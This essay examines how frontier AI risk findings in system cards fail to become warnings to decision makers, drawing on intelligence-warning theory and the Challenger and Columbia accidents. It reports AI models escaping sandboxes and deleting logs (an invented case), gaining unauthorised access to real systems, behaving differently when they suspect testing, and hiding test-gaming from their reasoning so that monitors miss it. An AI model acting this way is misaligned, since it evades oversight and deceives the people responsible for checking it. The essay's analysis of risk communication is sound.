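# Who is responsible for warning decision makers about the risks of frontier AI models

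## The difference between recording a risk and warning someone about it

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour and publish much of what they find. Most of it appears in a system card, which a company releases with a model to describe its abilities, test results, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, came out on 1 September and is more than 200 pages long. On the second page, Anthropic wrote about the danger that the model might act against its developers' intentions: "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low."

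Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and pointed to a longer report from August. But it didn't address the sentence to anyone in particular or ask for anything, and it had already decided to release the model. A member of the company's board and a government official could both read the sentence, take it seriously, and assume that somebody else was dealing with it.

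The sentence records a risk, but a warning would have to reach a decision maker, meaning a person or body able to stop, delay or change a model's training, testing or release, or to order others to do so. Who writes the documents and whether anyone has the job of giving that warning are separate questions, though the documents are the place to start.

### Three kinds of document

The safety framework comes first. It sets out a company's published rules on which risks it tests for, which results call for safeguards and who decides. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023 and counted twelve companies with such a document in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the rules require stronger safeguards or a halt. Nine state conditions for stopping a release,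 and eight state conditions for stopping development. The company's staff are meant to follow the framework, and outsiders can hold the company to it. A framework usually predates the model it is applied to, so it contains no findings about that model.

Those findings go into evaluation reports, which record tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The company writes some of these reports. Others come from external evaluators, which are outside organisations that test its models or investigate its incidents. The company's safety staff can read the reports before release, and the public tends to get a summary later. METR (2026), for example, assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.2 could do AI research and dated its observations 23 September. Its summary appeared 47 days later, on 9 November, the same day as Anthropic's release announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*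 (2026). METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

The system card comes last. Company staff write it, and customers, researchers, journalists and officials read it when the model has been released or is about to be. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the Fable 5.1 card, and stated that input from outside testers contributed to its decision to launch. So the tests can influence the decision, even though the public card arrives too late to do so. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) explains that a system card deals with one release, while a Risk Report covers the company's models and safeguards together. Anthropic discussed the move from "very low" to "low" in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which it published with redactions.

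### How a finding travels to a decision

In an invented case, a tester is checking a new model two weeks before its release. The tester runs it 200 times on a programming task inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. In six runs, the model gets out of the sandbox and reads files elsewhere. In two of those six, it then deletes the log entries that show what it did.

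The tester has the full transcripts and may be the only person who reads them. She can keep the finding from reaching anyone else by attributing it to a badly built sandbox. If she works for an external evaluator, the company may also have a say in how she words it, as Anthropic did with METR's summary.

Her evaluation lead has to fit forty results into a few pages. He shortens this one to "left the sandbox in 3% of runs". He leaves out the two runs in 200 where the model deleted logs, because they look like noise. Those runs are probably the most worrying part, since a model that removes evidence may have done so in other runs without anyone noticing.

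The internal safety group then compares the results with the company's capability thresholds. These commonly cover abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research. This finding crosses none of them, so the group isn't required to send it further. The group may also give it a severity rating. Anthropic's September card includes a real finding of this type, in which an outside testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and reported it "for transparency". That rating may well be right, but people higher up will use a rating to decide how much attention to give a finding, and they seldom have the transcripts to check it against.

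The executive who approves the release comes next, though formal authority differs between companies. At OpenAI, according to Samadi, staff report first on what a model can do and then on how well the safeguards work, an advisory group assesses the remaining risk, and the leadership makes the final decision and may accept that risk. The tester wanted to know what the model did, but the executive wants to know whether anything should stop the launch. She may have only one line to read: "Sandbox behaviour: minor, fix in progress."

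The board sees what management puts on its agenda, possibly after the model has been released. A government learns what the law requires the company to report and what the company volunteers. Google DeepMind's framework, as Samadi describes it, provides for telling government authorities when a serious risk to public safety remains unmitigated. Someone in the company first has to judge that a risk meets that description, and a finding that colleagues have already labelled minor is unlikely to be considered.

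Nobody in this chain has lied or broken a rule, and each person could defend what they cut. The executive still approves the release without knowing that the model deleted its logs.

### Four tests of an explicit warning

A message counts here as an explicit warning if it passes four tests:

1. It goes to a named person or body able to act on it.
2. It states how likely the danger is and how bad it would be.
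3. It asks for an action, or for a decision by a certain date.
4. It arrives in time to make a difference, and the recipient's answer goes on record.

Anthropic's sentence does best on the second test, because "catastrophic" gives the severity and "low" gives the likelihood, although different readers assign very different numbers to such words. It fails the first and third tests, and it fails the fourth because it is a public statement accompanying a release.

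This working definition is for comparing cases and has no legal force. It draws on the literature of intelligence warning, which grew out of attempts to alert governments to wars and coups. Sherman Kent, a leading figure in shaping analysis at the CIA, lectured on the problem after he retired in 1967. Davis assembled the surviving notes in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*. Kent considered a warning incomplete until the recipient "hears, believes, and acts", though the action could be as modest as calling colleagues together to discuss the threat. Before warning, he wanted analysts to judge how important the event was, how likely it was, and whether it was the right distance ahead, since a warning comes too late if the event is due that afternoon and too early if it is due next year.

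Cynthia Grabo specialised in strategic warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980. In *Anticipating Surprise*, originally a classified textbook from the early 1970s, Grabo (2002) held that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", and that the policymaker must know he has been warned. An ominous phrase deep in a long text gave little warning to an official who had time to read only the first paragraph. After a crisis, she noted, agencies would pick such phrases out of their old publications to show how well they had reported. She had also seen editors and other offices add so many caveats to a judgement that the analyst's meaning was lost.

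Grabo's main example is the Chinese intervention in the Korean War. US intelligence first detected Chinese troops in Korea around 26 October 1950. On 15 November an interagency committee reached a judgement that Grabo considered a substantial warning of a major intervention, though it could have been clearer and more forceful. The American-led forces kept advancing, and on 26 November the Chinese launched a massive offensive. Nobody could establish afterwards who had read the committee's judgement or how many had believed it. Grabo considered the episode a failure of warning because nobody in command had acted.

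The fourth test requires only an answer, which may be a refusal. If a warning counted only when the recipient acted on it, we could not tell an organisation whose staff kept quiet from one whose leaders heard the danger and went ahead, and the two need different remedies. In *The Warning Renaissance*, a study for the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) similarly considers a warning successful if it at least prompts a distinct decision. He calls a message an "explicit warning" when it goes to someone who has the authority to act and understands it as a warning, and he wants feedback so that the sender knows whether it worked. He writes that a cautionary paragraph at the end of a routine report is usually "more of an insurance policy" against later blame. He also describes a bystander effect in which every analyst shares the duty to warn, so each may assume that a colleague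 has done it.

Proctor would object to the third test because he thinks people who warn should prompt a decision without recommending its outcome. That rule suits intelligence officers, who have to stay out of policy. The head of evaluations at an AI company has less reason to withhold a recommendation, because she works for the same organisation as the executive and often knows which control would fix the problem. If she does want to stay neutral, she can still pass the test by asking for a decision by Thursday.

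Few real messages will clearly pass or fail all four tests. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) argues against sorting warnings into successes and failures at all. The tests are most useful for showing which part of a warning was missing.

### The same finding as a record and as a warning

Here is the invented sandbox finding as it might appear in a system card:

> In 6 of 200 runs on an internal programming task, the model read files outside its sandbox. In two of these runs it also removed log entries. We consider the risk of serious harm from this behaviour to be low. We have strengthened the sandbox and continue to monitor the model.

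And here it is as a message from the head of evaluations to the chief executive, twelve days before the planned release:

> You are due to approve this release on the 17th. In 6 of 200 test runs the model got out of its sandbox, and twice it deleted the evidence. Our engineers are already using it on servers that hold customer data. I estimate a one in ten chance that it will do the same there within a month. That is a judgement from thin evidence, and I could defend anything from one in thirty to one in four. If it happens, we could lose customer data and our logs might not show it. Please take the model off those servers by tomorrow evening and hold the release until we have repeated the test with logs it cannot edit. If you decide against either step, please reply with your reasons. I will ring you at nine tomorrow. If I have no answer by the end of the day, I will take this to the chair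 of the board's safety committee.

Both versions rest on the same 200 runs. The record is a fairly complete description, and a researcher might prefer it. The warning also says where the model is already running, which matters most to the executive, but it commits its author to a number that the tests cannot establish. Kent told his students that policymakers do not respond to hints. A conclusion that went further than the evidence would really jolt them, he said, but he thought drawing one was neither honest nor prudent. One way round this is to give a range and call it a judgement, though this sounds less sure.

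Warnings also take up the recipient's time and attention. Davis records Kent's view that analysts tend to warn too much because they dread a disaster they failed to mention, and that policymakers know this and discount what they hear. Kent thought that even a minor crisis in a small country might occupy a hundred officials. A chief executive who received a message like the one above for every odd test result would soon stop reading them. Most findings should only be recorded, and somebody has to choose the few that warrant a warning.

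### The case for documents that only record

A private message to one executive doesn't help anyone else. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that when developers report safety information, other developers can improve their own precautions, outside experts can check companies' claims, and governments can see what they need to regulate. They want reports to include near misses, which databases of AI harms mostly leave out.

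Records also let outsiders follow a judgement over time. They know that Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk because the company states the estimate in each successive card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the first, kept it at "low". Outsiders can also criticise what is recorded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the card for the next models two days after their release and strongly objected to how Anthropic had handled one of its threat models. Even Proctor, who criticises routine reports presented as warnings, accepts that they can keep a decision maker aware of an issue, which makes a later warning more effective.

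A public document may also be the wrong place for a warning, because an exact account of how a model got past a safeguard could help someone repeat it. Kolt and colleagues propose that companies share details of how they build and deploy their models only with governments, and share findings about risks with governments, independent experts and developers that report in return, all through secure channels. Outsiders may therefore see only the mild sentence in a system card, while a much blunter conversation takes place in private. Someone at Anthropic may have told the chief executive in August exactly what had changed and what to do about it.

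The card cannot show whether staff warned the company's leaders, because a company could publish the same sentence whether its staff warned them promptly or not at all. Finding out requires reading the internal messages, which outsiders usually see only when an investigation or a former employee discloses them.

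## The Challenger and Columbia decisions: engineers' warnings that did not reach the top

Investigators were able to read the internal messages after the United States lost two space shuttles. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. All seven crew members died in each accident. Before both accidents, engineers had told somebody at NASA, the US space agency, that they were worried about the part of the shuttle that failed. The officials who could have stopped Challenger's launch never heard about these concerns, and the managers running Columbia's mission heard a version that left out the engineers' main request.

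### The night before Challenger's launch

Two solid-fuel boosters helped launch the shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The joints opened slightly as a booster ignited, so the rings had to move quickly to keep the hot gas in. Rubber is harder and moves more slowly when it is cold. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

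Thiokol answered to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, where Lawrence Mulloy managed the booster project and Stanley Reinartz was his boss. Above them, Arnold Aldrich ran the shuttle programme from Houston, and Jesse Moore headed space flight at NASA headquarters.

On the afternoon of 27 January, the forecast temperature for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers raised their concern with Marshall by telephone at 5.45 pm. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, heard a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Aldrich, but Reinartz thought the engineers had raised questions that needed looking into and decided not to take the matter higher.

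A second call began at 8.45 pm, with 34 people at three sites. Boisjoly showed that the most soot had leaked past a primary O-ring on the coldest launch so far, in January 1985. Thiokol had calculated that the rings were at 53°F (12°C) that day. Somebody pointed out that soot had also leaked on a launch at 75°F (24°C). When the listeners asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

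Thiokol's recommendation against launching came close to an explicit warning by the four tests. It lacked only an estimate of how likely the danger was. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Witnesses remembered Mulloy asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. He told the commission that he had been objecting to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

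Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their sketches and photographs again until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without asking the engineers to vote. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The line had been on mute during the break, so NASA's managers hadn't heard the engineers' second round of objections.

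They did hear from Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, who kept arguing for a delay. They told him it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points in an advisory capacity. At about 11.30 pm Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They discussed ice on the pad and the rough sea facing the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the two-hour argument over the O-rings. Mulloy thought the issue belonged at his own level of management and that Thiokol had now resolved it.

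Aldrich, Moore, the launch director Gene Thomas and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all later told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, had learned at 5 am that some people at Thiokol had initially opposed the launch. But he was outside the chain that approved launches, and he had seen Thiokol's signed fax recommending it, so he told nobody.

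### The flights that nobody counted

The argument about temperature went badly for the engineers partly because both sides looked only at flights with damaged O-rings. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage, and a pattern appeared:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |
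| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of finding all four of the coldest flights among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the pattern, because the commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the results. Every number in the table was available on 27 January, but neither NASA nor Thiokol had done the comparison. Boisjoly's suspicion was correct, but the chart he took into the call was weak evidence for it.

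### The foam strike on Columbia

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. After 81.7 seconds, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA (2013) estimated that the piece was 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide, and was moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle. The foam broke through the heat protection on the wing's leading edge. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that during re-entry, superheated air came in through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure.

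Columbia spent 16 days in orbit, so there was time to look at the wing. Cameras on the ground had filmed the strike, but none clearly showed the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which the military could have taken from the ground or from a satellite. The group that analysed the launch film made the first request. Four days later a manager at United Space Alliance, the main shuttle contractor, asked NASA's Lambert Austin what it would take to get images. Austin called the Defense Department's liaison office but stressed that he was only gathering information.

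The third request for images came from the Debris Assessment Team, the NASA and contractor engineers working out what the foam had done. Everyone on the team wanted images. Rodney Rocha, the co-chair, wrote to an engineering manager that without better images their answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". He sent the request through his own engineering directorate rather than to the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, largely because the flight's managers had taken so little part in the debris team's work. The shuttle's managers declined to ask for images.

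Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which discussed the foam at its 21 January meeting after a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. Ham played down its importance for the current mission because "there is not much we can do about it". She was more interested in the reasoning that had allowed shuttles to keep flying after earlier foam losses, since a flaw in it could delay the next mission. Later that morning she wrote to her boss that this reasoning "was lousy then and still is".

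Her belief that nothing could be done removed the main reason for finding out. It may also have been wrong. Tufte, in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science*, thought that better analysis during the flight might have led to a rescue attempt.

### The slide and its last line

While they waited for pictures, the engineers had to rely on a model called Crater, which estimated how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater predicted that the foam would go deeper than the tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted this, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in earlier tests. Those tests had used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The debris team estimated that the foam was up to 640 times as large (1,920 cubic inches), and the board later estimated that it was 400 times as large (1,200 cubic inches). Nobody knew whether Crater would overestimate or underestimate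 the damage from something that size.

The team presented its analysis to the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering support group that reported to Ham's team. One slide, prepared by Boeing, was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". It had bullets at several levels of indentation, and the last line, indented beneath another bullet, was "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test". The ramp was the part of the tank that had shed the foam.

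Edward Tufte, a Yale professor who studies how people present information, analysed the slide for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. He pointed out that "conservatism" in the title referred to the choice of models, not the predicted damage to the shuttle. He counted six levels of hierarchy for 11 simple sentences. The words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings that ranged from a barely relevant test result to damage that would kill the crew. In one line the engineers acknowledged that "it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity", where "it" meant damage to the tiles. Tufte suggested retitling the slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

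Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, a discussion on his website, blamed the software as well as the people who wrote the slide. He argued that PowerPoint leads people to write in clipped phrases and ranked fragments, and is unfit for serious technical work. Karl Keller, a communications consultant, replied there that a neatly typed document would have contained the same muddled thinking. Keller has a point, since the slide's conclusion didn't follow from its evidence. But the layout made the error much harder to catch, because a busy manager would read the title first and might well stop there.

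Another reader, the advertising writer David Glover, posted his own version, saying that the tests had used small pieces of foam, that the real piece was much larger, and that nobody knew how much damage it could do. In a second slide, he recommended that NASA inspect the shuttle by any means available, such as spy satellites or a spacewalk. The debris team had intended to make a similar point, but the demoralised engineers left out their slide about needing better images, according to a passage of the board's report that Tufte quotes.

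After the 40-minute briefing, the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room gave the Mission Management Team a spoken summary, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes as a three-minute discussion topic. He believed the Boeing analysis was rigorous, and his summary left out its uncertainties.

The hole was in the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge, so even a perfect slide about the tiles would not have identified it. The team had also considered a strike on the panels, but had judged from old tests with small pieces of ice that the foam would not get through. A photograph could have corrected the calculations for both the tiles and the panels.

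### Proof, requests and the people in between

NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its equipment was ready to fly, but that expectation reversed on the night before Challenger's launch. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund told the Rogers Commission. He hadn't noticed the change until days afterwards. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, suggested to Boisjoly that such proof was impossible. Five of the seals held even on the fatal flight, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

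Columbia's engineers were in a similar position, because they needed pictures to show that the wing was in danger but couldn't get them without first showing that it was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that an organisation doing something this risky should have required proof that the shuttle was safe.

A concern could also reach the right person and have no effect because it contained no clear request. On the morning of Challenger's launch, engineers at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice from the pad might hit it. Rocco Petrone, the head of Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers at the launch site to make sure NASA knew Rockwell felt it was not safe to launch. In the meeting with Aldrich, one of them said that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich understood this as a small extra risk that nobody could measure. He noted that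 Rockwell had not asked him to stop, and he went ahead. The ice didn't cause the accident, but the Rogers Commission considered the launch decision questionable because of the ice as well, and agreed with Aldrich that Rockwell's position had been ambiguous.

Most of what NASA's leaders knew about the O-rings had passed through Marshall. In February 1985, after the coldest launch to date, Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to a review at his own centre. It included the judgement that low temperature made leaks more likely. The Rogers Commission found that by the time of the headquarters review, those pages had been reduced to a single chart, which listed the risk as acceptable and didn't mention temperature. The justification rested partly on the second O-ring serving as a backup, although NASA had officially stopped treating it as one in December 1982.

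That July, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, then waived it for six consecutive flights. Aldrich and Moore did not know about the constraint or the waivers. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, but this was an internal rule and lacked the force of the laws that require named people in some industries to report danger.

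Someone did have to decide which disputes senior managers heard about. By 2003 the shuttle programme listed 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and 3,233 of them were flying under waivers. No programme manager could have reopened every argument about them. The problem in January 1986 was that Mulloy and Reinartz had taken one side of the argument and also decided whether their superiors needed to know about it.

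### Diane Vaughan's objection

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan, a sociologist whom the Columbia board later consulted, argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and that the engineers' case looked weak by the standards both groups used at the time. She rejected the view that the managers knew the danger and gambled. The danger signal looks clear in hindsight, but those on the call had to pick it out from years of mixed and often reassuring evidence.

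Vaughan calls the process that led them there the normalisation of deviance. Engineers see something the design doesn't allow for, such as a scorched O-ring. They study it, find a reason to think it tolerable, and fly again. When nothing terrible happens, the scorching becomes part of normal experience, and they compare the next case with that experience instead of the original design. Each step can seem reasonable to careful people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used Vaughan's phrase when it compared the two accidents. It also found that foam from the same part of the tank had come off on about one flight in ten.

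Much of the testimony supports her. Mulloy could cite two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, although neither used a real joint. In other tests, rings had sealed even with cuts more than twice as deep as the worst erosion found in that type of joint after a flight. Seven weeks before the launch, McDonald himself had written to NASA asking it to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, though he noted that a full solution would take some time. Hardy thought the teleconference was much like the discussions before other launches.

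Hindsight also affects the commission's claim that NASA would probably not have launched if the decision makers had known all the facts. Thomas testified that he would have stopped the launch, but he said so after seven people had died. Aldrich had heard about an unmeasured danger from the ice on the morning of the launch and had gone ahead. He might have treated Thiokol's original recommendation differently, because it was much clearer than Rockwell's, gave a specific temperature and had a vice president's support, but nobody can be sure.

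Vaughan's objection is a good defence of the people who misjudged the evidence, but a weaker defence of the decision not to tell Aldrich about the dispute. If the data were ambiguous, he needed to know that the contractor had first opposed the launch and then changed its mind within half an hour. Delay was also an option if the question couldn't be settled that night. In the first telephone call, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, when the air would be warmer.

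The objection is even weaker for Columbia. The debris team wanted a photograph because its members couldn't tell whether the wing was broken, and the Defense Department had already started work on getting one.

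## How system cards word their risk findings

On Boeing's slide about the foam that hit Columbia, the title and the line that undermined it were a few inches apart. AI companies' documents are much longer, so a reassuring judgement and the caveat that weakens it may be dozens of pages apart, or in separate documents. Companies often state the caveat frankly, but a reader who stops at the summary may miss it, and one who finds it may still have to work out how it affects the judgement.

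### Where companies put the judgement and the caveat

System cards often refer to misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and evaluation awareness, which means that it recognises when it is being tested.

The table pairs headline judgements with the caveats that most weaken them. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from four companies and is the main source for the OpenAI and Meta entries. Meta's caveat comes from *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and Google's comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*.

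| Company and model | Headline judgement | Caveat | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Risk of catastrophic harm is "low rather than very low" | "Increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests | Both in the summary, on page 2 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low" | "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" | Judgement on page 2 of the card, caveat on page 68 of the August *Risk Report* |
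| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | The model reached no critical capability level | The approach to misalignment risk is "exploratory" | Judgement in the model card, caveat in a separate report |
| OpenAI, o1 (December 2024) | "Medium" risk overall | Test results are a lower bound on the risk | Both in the card |
| Meta, Muse Spark (2026) | The risk left after safeguards is acceptable | The model voiced more awareness of being tested than any other that Apollo Research had seen | Judgement in Meta's report, caveat from an external evaluator |

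Anthropic gave the August caveat its own heading, listed in the table of contents, three pages before the overall risk assessment, so its distance from the executive summary is not evidence of concealment. But the executive summary starts 59 pages earlier, on page 9, and the document runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A board member who opens the Opus 5.5 card finds the word "low" and a reference to that document.

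OpenAI's caveat changes its headline most directly. Better prompting, further training or longer runs might have brought out more ability than the tests did, so "medium" meant "at least medium". Google's caveat limits what its headline covers. Google defines a critical capability level as an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. The finding that a model reached none of these levels is less reassuring about misalignment if Google is still working out how to assess that risk.

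xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) begins without a judgement of this kind. The opening paragraphs praise the model's performance and list the areas tested, including malicious use and loss of control, but give no overall rating. That avoids a misleading headline, though it leaves a busy reader to form one from the results.

When a company states that a model has not reached a threshold, readers also can't tell how close it came. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic supported one such judgement by saying its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development. Days before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released in November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic still judged that the new model did not cross the threshold. That may be correct if the threshold is 2, but a decision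 maker would want to know that METR's range extended well above it.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the suspicion of being tested

In section 2.4 of the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic kept its rating of misalignment risk at "low". Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

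The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of the model and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure appears in the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, 23 days after the model's release.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own measure. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states to review transcripts of automated tests, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is compatible with the 96% because a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion.

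As a hypothetical example, suppose a model misbehaves in 31 of 1,000 test runs, or 3.1%, and suspects a test in 960 of the 1,000 runs. Only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. All 31 failures could be among those 40, a failure rate of 78%, or none of them could. Neither extreme is likely, but both are consistent with the overall rate of 3.1%. Even zero failures in those 40 runs would rule out only failure rates above about 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

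One experiment suggests that tests make at least some models look better than they are, though the direction of the error isn't obvious. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how researchers edited a model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages about being in a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages. The effect was clear but incomplete, and the researchers did not fully understand why.

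Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that a model takes less care when it mistakes a real system for part of a test. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

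Although cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure evaluation awareness, his main complaint is that the card contains little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. The complaint is a good one because, without an estimate, readers know that they should trust the rating less but not by how much.

Anthropic published the caveat that the model often suspected it was being tested, but placed it far from the risk rating. The rating is in chapter 2, the UK institute's testing is in section 6.5.7, and the evidence from inside the model is in section 6.6. Anthropic could have written "low, based on tests that the model often suspected were tests". With those ten extra words in the headline, a board member would have known what to ask about.

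### Gemini 4 Argon and the unmentioned shortcuts

Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October 2026. One of its reassuring findings was that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

Google also disclosed a mistake in a training run. The company wanted to penalize shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault, but it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

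The model had partly learned to leave the shortcuts out of its reasoning, so the reasoning was still the best place to look for them but had become less reliable. Anyone who judged the run by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

The training error weakens one kind of evidence that Argon didn't sabotage anything, though it doesn't show that Argon did. As the AI Security Institute explains, developers typically use one AI model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and its reasoning. A training error can make the reasoning look clean, so finding no sign of sabotage there is weaker evidence. The error doesn't affect records of the model's actions, so the monitoring result deserves more trust if it came from those.

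Google used the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. That is a sensible lesson for people who train models, and most of them would see at once why it matters. An executive or official would probably read it as an example of good practice, and might not connect it with the finding about sabotage. Google's caveat is still more useful than Anthropic's in one respect, because the figures before and after the mistake show how large the effect was.

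### How readers interpret words of probability

Over the past year, Anthropic has also used "very low" to describe different levels of risk. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's deployed models to be "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Sonnet 5 "very low" as well, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

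The summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, described the model's alignment risk as "low". On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low", to match section 2.4 of the same card. By September the company considered the difference important enough to announce a change from "very low" to "low". Someone who read only the June summary could not have known that "low" was a mistake there and a deliberate change later.

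The phrase "recent incident disclosures" in the September card is also vague. It presumably refers to Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July of three of the four break-ins at outside organisations. Readers would have understood far better why the rating had changed if Anthropic had written "Our models broke into other organisations' computers during tests".

The CIA analyst Sherman Kent found the same problem with wording in the 1950s and described it in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951 his office told the US government that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked him how likely that meant, Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65%. The official was startled because he had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and their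 answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent asked only a handful of colleagues, and after the fact, so this was closer to an anecdote than an experiment. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested this properly with reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC defines terms such as "very likely" (a probability above 90%) and "very unlikely" (below 10%).

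In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each phrase was meant to convey. Some readers saw only the words, some also had the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each phrase. Readers tended to choose figures closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they underestimated "very likely" and overestimated "very unlikely". Their answers also varied with their views on climate change. Readers' answers were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the range.

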